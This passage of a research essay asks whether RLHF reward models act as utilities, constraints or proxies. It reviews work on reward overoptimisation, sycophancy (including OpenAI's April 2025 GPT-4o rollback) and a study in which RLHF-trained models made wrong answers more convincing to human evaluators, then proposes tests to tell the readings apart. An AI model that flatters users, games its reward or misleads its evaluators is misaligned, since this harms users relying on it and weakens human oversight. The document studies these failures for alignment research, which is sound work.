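Gentle optimisation mostly replaces the 0.6 answer with the 0.9 answer, but harder optimisation replaces the 0.9 answer with the rare one, which makes up 86% of answers at the lowest β. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so anyone who checked it on typical outputs would have found little wrong.

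Gao and colleagues measured benefit by the score of another reward model. They acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between labels and what people want. It shows how far a reward model can depart from the single, consistent judge it was trained to imitate. In real RLHF, the judges also make mistakes.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) qualifies the curve by noting that an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes this more precise with a mathematical model. When the reward reverses the order of the best answers, the policy's win rate looks acceptable at first but collapses as KL grows. When the reward ranks only the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the win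 rate soon comes close to the best possible. A reward that was accurate only about which answers are unacceptable would therefore be a poor guide for heavy optimisation, which depends on how the best answers are ranked.

DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way at high KL, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the one before.

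In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 held-out examples as training raised its proxy reward. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The case shows that training on a bad proxy can reduce factual correctness, but it isn't evidence that human preferences would produce that proxy.

### Agreement instead of correction

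Most of these studies use "sycophancy" to mean endorsing what a user believes even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, mostly against known correct answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised arguments more if the user claimed to have written them.

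To find out whether people's preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

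More recent work suggests the bias is even smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Arena votes, HH-RLHF and the Community Alignment dataset, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate and therefore not flattery.

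A small average bias can still have a large effect on particular prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will increase agreement with a false belief. In the notation used here, their result for ideal training comes to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M(agreeing) / M(correcting)

M is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers of a given type. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Corrections score higher on average, 1 against 0.3. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.82. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 5.6, because the few agreeing answers that score 3 now make up most of M for that type. Training can therefore make a policy more likely to flatter even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

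Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models score agreement above correction. For each question with a false suggestion, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average reward. Best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Across all questions, the model agreed with false suggestions more often after PPO training than before.

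Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on any reward. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 open models at different stages of training. A claim placed before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", shifted the answers of every base model, and did so more when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable person. By contrast, base models largely kept their answers after a bare objection from the user, while every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them.

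Two of the post-trained models had only had supervised fine-tuning, so a model can start giving in to objections when it is trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is therefore not by itself evidence about the reward model. Shapira and colleagues' direct comparison of scores is better evidence.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so much that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on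 Monday.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its usual tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

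In this case, approval and expert judgement disagreed before release, and the experts turned out to be right. But nobody published a measurement of harm to users, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause of the problem.

OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If so, the ratings were a fairly good record of bad answers but a worse guide to which acceptable answer was best. Shapira and colleagues suggest why user ratings might be especially prone to this. A person who shares the false belief in a prompt will tend to favour an answer that agrees with it, and raters are most likely to share that belief when they also wrote the prompt. They have not tested this conjecture.

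### Evaluators and wrong answers

Flattery is at least easy to recognise once someone points it out. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training could make ordinary mistakes harder to spot in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured benefit as factual correctness on one task and task success on another.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task. They paid evaluators more for correct judgements and didn't tell them whether an output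 came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tended to try. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not become lazier.

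When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result by making the setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a LessWrong post about the critique, they acknowledge that their counter-evidence "is not comprehensive".

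Even without the alleged bugs, the programming reward was not a model of human preferences, because it gave credit for passing the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators relied on similar tests. The table therefore shows that wrong answers can become more persuasive under a poor reward, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The size of the effect will remain doubtful until someone repeats the study with a corrected setup and new evaluators.

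### Ratings before and after the consequences

An annotator who rates advice has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features gets a good rating before the buyer is disappointed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on immediate ratings with training on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome.

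In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers had to find a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The study defined true utility by what the shopper bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid 500 dollars when the cheapest cost 400 would score 0.8.

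The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model acted as the rater during training and provided 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice. In simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, which fell below zero with PPO. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two trained chatbots. They rated the chatbot immediately, and again after those who had bought a product learned whether it met their requirement.

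| Training feedback | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Later rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the chatbots almost equally good, but one of them left people much better off by the other measures, which combine task success with what users reported later. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

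The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Saying that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change whether it does, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. The simulation can contain mistakes without rewarding the chatbot for misleading the user.

The experiment suits the method unusually well. Shoppers couldn't check the features themselves, and the outcome was a single fact that became known at once. The results of career or medical advice may take years to become clear, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex cases will need other forms of simulation. The raters during training were also not people. Participants did not try the chatbot as it was before training, so only the simulations support the claim that training on immediate ratings made it worse.

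### Gains from preference training

Preference training can also improve answers by measures other than approval. Shapira and colleagues found that selecting more strongly for reward made answers more accurate on the 60% to 70% of questions where the reward models favoured corrections. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot on comparisons, and although the training covered only shopping, the chatbot did better on general tests of truthfulness. Its average score for avoiding invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while a version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43.

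Reward models may also contain more information about truth than their ordinary scores reflect. When Sharma and colleagues gave the Claude 2 reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, selecting answers by its scores produced more truthful ones than selecting by its ordinary scores. The weights were the same in both cases, so the reward model could partly distinguish true answers from agreeable ones, but its ordinary scores rewarded truth too little.

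*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that asking annotators "which response is better?" leads to sycophancy, because agreement with the user looks like quality and still influences the choice when annotators reduce a complicated judgement to a single answer. It concludes that no amount of preference data can remove the problem and that developers should rely on prohibitions instead. It is right that more data won't remove a bias that annotators share. But Liang and colleagues kept the comparisons and changed what the rater knew, and much of the gap between approval and benefit disappeared, which counts against blaming the question itself.

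Another repair subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers on prompts that contain a false belief. Shapira and colleagues show that this is the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. The penalty is β × log(M(agreeing)/M(correcting)), or 0.86 in the example above with β at 0.5. This repair requires reliably detecting agreement with a false belief, which is hard when the belief is only implied.

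### Flattery and the constraint reading

All these failures count against the utility reading, at least where raters can't easily check an answer. Most also count against the constraint reading, since a pure filter would not favour a flattering answer over an honest one that nobody flagged. Such a filter also would not produce Gao and colleagues' curve, because once the flagged answers were gone, the policy would have no more reward to gain and would stop changing.

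A defender of the constraint reading could reply that annotators flag blunt corrections as rude. If a model agrees with a false belief half the time and corrects it the other half, a filter that removes half of the corrections makes the model agree two times in three, even though the reward only removes outputs. This may well explain part of the effect. It doesn't easily explain a chatbot that also starts fuelling people's anger, or one that invents an 8K television, because a filter against rudeness wouldn't make either more common.

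The weaker constraint reading allows small differences in reward between acceptable answers, as long as they carry little information about utility. But hard optimisation pushes answers towards agreement on a large minority of prompts, as the proxy reading predicts. If the differences were only noise, it would push answers in a different direction on each prompt.

The gaps may still be small. A feature that changes an annotator's choice by 6 points, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, compared with 4.6 for an answer that 99% of annotators reject. A plot of the scores would mainly show a large drop for unacceptable answers, as expected under the constraint reading. But with β at 0.1, ideal training on a gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by 11, so training on a reward model that looks mostly like a filter can still teach a chatbot to flatter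 users.

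## Tests that would tell the readings apart

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to answer other questions, so many of the results fit more than one reading. The five tests in the table below are meant to distinguish the readings. Each needs a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer. Researchers could randomly assign answers to people who need them and record who fixes a program or passes an exam, much as Liang and colleagues recorded which televisions shoppers bought.

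| Test | Utility reading | Constraint reading | Proxy reading | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlate reward with benefit among unflagged answers | Clearly positive | Near zero | Positive only where people like what helps them | Noise in the measure of benefit |
| 2. Retrain without red-team data | Ordinary scores still track benefit | Ordinary scores have little order left | Ordinary scores still track approval | Safety data teach more than prohibitions |
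| 3. Add benefit at a fixed small risk | Reward rises past that of a refusal | Reward stays below that of a refusal | Reward rises with apparent benefit, real or not | Added text changes length and risk too |
| 4. Optimise harder | Benefit keeps rising | Benefit levels off once flagged answers are gone | Approval rises while benefit stalls or falls | Errors on answers unlike the training data |
| 5. Score unfamiliar situations | Scores still track benefit | Scores have little order | Scores follow tone and polish | Values inherited from the base model |

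### Reward and benefit among acceptable answers

For the first test, researchers collect several answers to each prompt. Reviewers flag unacceptable answers before anyone sees the reward scores, because otherwise a defender of the constraint reading could call any low-scoring answer unacceptable. The researchers then drop the flagged answers and correlate reward with benefit among the rest, separately for each prompt, since scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

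Suppose they left the flagged answers in. Reviewers flag 20% of answers, flagged answers score 5 points lower on average than the others, and scores within each group have a variance of 1. The variance between the groups is the share flagged, times the share not flagged, times the square of the gap:

0.2 × 0.8 × 5² = 4

Flagging explains 4 of the total variance of 5, or 80%. On prompts where reviewers flag only 2% of answers, the variance between the groups falls to 0.02 × 0.98 × 5² = 0.49, and flagging explains 0.49/1.49, or about 33%. The same reward model therefore looks like a constraint on the first set of prompts and a graded score on the second.

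The correlation with benefit is just as misleading. If benefit has the same gap and the same variance within each group, the figures are:

| Share flagged | Correlation within each group | Correlation across all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.66 |

A reward can correlate with benefit at 0.8 overall and contain no information about which acceptable (unflagged) answer is better, so a test must also report the correlation within unflagged answers. If scores and benefits are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.5 means that they rank about two in three pairs of answers in the same order, compared with one in two when the correlation is zero.

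Noise in the measure of benefit would bias the test toward the constraint reading. If half of the variance in measured benefit is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.35. Giving each answer to two separate groups of people would reveal how much noise there is.

The researchers should also record approval and compare pairs of answers that people liked equally but that helped them to different degrees. Under the utility reading, the reward model would score the more beneficial answer higher, while under the proxy reading it would score both about the same. The nearest existing result comes from Christian and colleagues, who found that eight of ten reward models made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones. However, a one-word answer has hardly any benefit to measure.

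### Removing the red-team data

The second test compares three reward models trained from the same base model with the same settings. One is trained on all the comparisons, another on all except the red-team comparisons, and a third on all except an equal number of ordinary ones, to measure the effect of a smaller dataset. All three readings allow scores for dangerous answers to rise when the red-team data are removed, so the useful results come from ordinary prompts. If the reward consisted mostly of prohibitions, the model trained without red-team data should give ordinary answers nearly equal scores or scores with no stable pattern.

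Tanwar and Atanasova have in effect run a small version of this test, without the third model and without measuring benefit. Across 17 tests of helpfulness, their reward models averaged 51% accuracy without the harmlessness data and 50% with it, and accuracy on any single test changed by no more than 8 points. Both versions scored GPT-4 Turbo's answer above a much weaker model's in nearly nine out of ten easy pairs, so these models learned at least a rough ranking of ordinary answers from the helpfulness data alone. It is unclear whether that ranking reflects benefit or polish, since both versions also did far worse than chance on most of the pairs designed to penalise superficial helpfulness.

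It is less clear what to remove from newer datasets. In the safety data that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes for a recent Nvidia model, both harmful answers and needless refusals of safe prompts count as rejected. Removing all of this data would remove the training on when to help along with the prohibition on harmful answers, so the test should remove the two kinds of pair separately.

### Adding benefit while the risk stays the same

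Suppose someone locked out of their flat asks how to get in. Every answer in a series contains the same short explanation of how a pin lock works, which a burglar might conceivably use. Each successive answer adds advice that helps the resident but not a burglar, such as what a locksmith should charge or when the landlord has to pay. The researchers compare each answer's score with that of a plain refusal.

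If the explanation lowers the score by 1 point and each addition raises it by 0.4, the answer outscores the refusal after three additions. If the explanation lowers the score by 5 points, it takes thirteen. Enough additions will outweigh any finite deduction, so a single series can't distinguish a cautious utility from a prohibition. A second series should contain an explanation that is much more likely to help a burglar. On the utility reading, the deduction grows with the risk, whereas a prohibition deducts the same amount whenever it applies.

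The series also needs dummy additions that match the useful ones in length and polish but help nobody. If they raise the score as much as the useful ones, the proxy reading is right about this kind of prompt. Independent reviewers would have to confirm that the additions left the risk unchanged, which is harder for medical or chemical questions than for questions about locks.

The evidence is partial and mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that most of the reward models they tested gave the top score to a different response when the user's stated motive changed, as expected if the deduction depends on risk. But the cost model that Pandit and colleagues examined classed advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because of the vocabulary.

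### Optimising harder

A trained policy can do badly because training failed, even when the reward is accurate. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) raises this as one objection to judging a reward by the policy it produces. Best-of-n sampling from the reference model avoids the problem because it doesn't train a policy. Researchers can raise n and measure the benefit of the selected answers.

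With 20% of answers flagged, the chance that all of four samples are flagged is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the reward model only filters out flagged answers, benefit should therefore stay nearly flat beyond n = 4. If reward and benefit instead correlate at 0.5 among acceptable answers, and both are bell-shaped, best-of-4 beats a random acceptable answer by about half a standard deviation of benefit and best-of-16 by about 0.9. Benefit could also level off because the reference model produced no better answers. Choosing the best of the same samples by measured benefit would show how much improvement was still possible.

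A fall at very high n is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so the model could rank ordinary answers by utility and still fail under heavy optimisation. A fall between 4 and 16 samples would be much stronger evidence against the utility reading.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with PPO against 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine standard tests. The average started at 54.1, and in the best run it rose above the 60.3 scored by a comparable model trained with DPO. This suggests some real gain, because success on such tests is closer to benefit than approval is. But they counted the best checkpoint of each run, so the scores would not show any later decline.

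### Situations nobody has flagged

The last test uses prompts about situations that the preference data don't contain. For example, an AI agent running a greenhouse might cut the heating bill by switching off a sensor that a neighbour's pump relies on. Annotators have probably never compared answers about that, but researchers would search the data to make sure. They would then have experts judge the likely benefit of several courses of action and compare those judgments with the reward model's scores.

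A low score for switching off the sensor wouldn't refute the constraint reading, since a network may extend a prohibition on harming others to new cases. How the reward model ranks the acceptable options is better evidence. Gleave and colleagues give an example of why this ranking matters. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is available, the agent chooses it and so appears perfectly reliable. In a new setting without A, it picks C, the user's least preferred option.

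A reward model's sensible ranking of responses could also come from its base model. In experiments by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, differences between base models sometimes remained after training on 100,000 comparisons. When scoring answers to a question about the best thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. A reward model that scores the fair option highest in an unfamiliar case may therefore do so because it was built on Llama. Training several copies on increasing amounts of preference data would help identify the source, because a ranking that improves with more data probably comes from the annotators.

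### Distances between reward functions

It might seem simpler to calculate how far a reward model is from utility or from a pure prohibition. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences between two rewards that can't affect which policy is best, then correlates what remains. For single replies, the first step amounts to subtracting the average score for the prompt from each answer's score. The distance is:

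EPIC distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. If the distance between a learned reward and the true reward is small, the best policy for the learned reward scores almost as high on the true reward as the true reward's own best policy, provided that the comparison covered the kinds of answers both policies give.

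*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when one of the two rewards is a yes-or-no label, the EPIC distance depends on the correlation between a continuous variable and a binary one. In the variance example, when reviewers flag 20% of the answers to each prompt, the correlation between score and flag is √0.8, or 0.89, and the reward model's distance from a pure prohibition is 0.23. When they flag 2%, the same reward model's distance is 0.46. Gleave and colleagues found EPIC fairly insensitive to the choice of cases in their experiments, but in this example the choice doubles the distance.

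*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where the rewards are inaccurate. For a chatbot, this could mean scoring a recipe as the answer to a tax question.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a later family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Worst-case regret, the most someone can lose by choosing policies with one reward instead of the other, is low exactly when the STARC distance is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that EPIC lacks this property, because two rewards can rank every policy identically and still be almost as far apart as EPIC allows. That problem involves rewards that depend on what happens after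 an action, so it matters more for agents and long conversations than for single replies.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance was harder to estimate in a larger environment. In a simulated robotics task, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90, though their true distance was 0, and the estimate for an exactly opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order. The space of possible chatbot answers is far larger, so a small distance there would be very hard to establish.

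Neither measure provides the true utility to compare with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distance measures for datasets that already contain true rewards. Where there are none, Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of similar reward models, reasoning that several methods are less likely to reach the same wrong result. But reward models can resemble one another because they share a base model, such as Llama, and a cluster may reflect only that. Christian, Thompson and colleagues report that the base model accounts for over a quarter of the variance in how reward models' token rankings differ.

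### Benchmarks as evidence

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best-scoring model in the paper, with 8 billion parameters, reached 96.7% on safety, 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

The factual result counts against a strict constraint reading, because few safety policies forbid subtle factual mistakes. It is weaker evidence for the utility reading, because language models wrote some of the wrong answers on instructions to include errors, and two language models judged which answers were accurate. The higher safety score doesn't mean that the reward contains mostly prohibitions. The categories differ in difficulty, and the same model scored 98.4% at telling answers that address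 the question from ones that miss the point.

A category called Ties tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and any wrong answer much lower. Several leading models score above 80% on Ties. This success fits the utility and constraint readings equally well, because a utility would also be the same for equally good answers.

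Benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness better for best-of-N sampling than for PPO. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks. With PPO, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, unless the reward model came from a different line of base models than the policy or was trained on different prompts. In those cases, some top-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

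In other comparisons, reward models' benchmark scores did not reliably predict the quality of the policies trained with them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had comparable benchmark scores, and reward rose steadily during training with each. One policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction tests, while the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and claims that its own benchmark matches policy quality more closely.

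A benchmark score is a reasonable first check on whether a reward model gives higher ratings to the answers researchers have already judged better. It mostly doesn't measure how much better those answers are or whether they would have helped anyone.

### Which reward models outsiders can examine

Major labs have now openly released reward models, although Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit lab had done so. Malik and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, released reward models with their benchmark, and Nvidia has since published reward models that it used to train its own chatbots. Nvidia released the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), a hosting company's copy of Nvidia's description. In June, Nvidia released the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest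 model. It also published Ultra's base and finished versions and datasets used in training, and its technical report adds the training recipes and reinforcement learning environments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have released the reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude models by prompting the finished chatbots to judge answers, so those results are not evidence about the rewards used to train them.

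Nvidia's releases make most of the five tests possible on a real developer's reward, though with some complications. The released reward models take two answers together, generate written reasoning about them, then give each a helpfulness score and rank the pair. FriendliAI lists the helpfulness scale as 1 to 5, so a forbidden answer can score at most 4 points below an excellent one. An answer's score may also change with the answer beside it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes RLHF with a similar reward model. Its method compares every pair of answers to a prompt, combines the results, then adjusts for length and adds a bonus for good short answers. Testers would have to reproduce all of these steps to study the reward the policy was trained on.

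The June model accepts written principles and scores answers by them (FriendliAI, 2026). Researchers could give it a principle that covers only harm, then one that covers only usefulness, and see which set of scores is closer to its usual scores.

The second test remains the hardest for outsiders to run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that no one can reproduce training from the weights without the data and code. Even with both, most universities couldn't repeatedly retrain a reward model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

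For closed chatbots, outsiders can observe only the finished product. When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after training, researchers can estimate an implicit reward from the change in probabilities. Christian, Thompson and colleagues checked their version of this method by training a small Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the method recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. But the estimate reflects every change between the two versions, including supervised fine-tuning. A developer could allow much better tests without publishing any weights, by letting researchers submit prompts with answers and returning the reward model's scores. That would be enough for the first, third and fifth tests, and for best-of-n sampling in the fourth.

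### Which results should change minds

Defenders of the utility reading should give it up if reward and benefit are nearly unrelated among unflagged answers, even on questions where annotators could easily check the facts. This test needs a measure of benefit reliable enough to detect a modest correlation. They should also give it up if dummy additions raise the score as much as useful ones.

The constraint reading fails if that correlation is clearly positive and benefit keeps rising after sampling has removed the flagged answers. It also fails if the scores track approval instead of benefit, because they would still have a stable order that no prohibition explains. Claiming that annotators had really flagged all the less popular answers would not rescue the reading, because the constraint would then be grading answers rather than ruling some out.

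The proxy reading would be hard to defend if the more beneficial of two equally popular answers reliably scored higher, and if benefit continued to rise with approval as optimisation increased. Its defenders would need to specify in advance what the reward tracks, because "something other than utility" is consistent with almost any disappointing result.

The five tests would not settle every disagreement. One person might describe a reward as a utility with a heavy penalty for harm, and another might describe the same reward as a constraint with graded scores for everything else. If they agree on the order among acceptable answers and on how the penalty changes with risk, they expect the same result from every experiment and differ only in what they call the reward. The tests also can't separate the proxy and utility readings for someone who defines utility as whatever annotators approve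 of. Under that definition, the two readings are the same claim whenever the proxy is approval, and a flattering answer that annotators prefer has high utility by definition.
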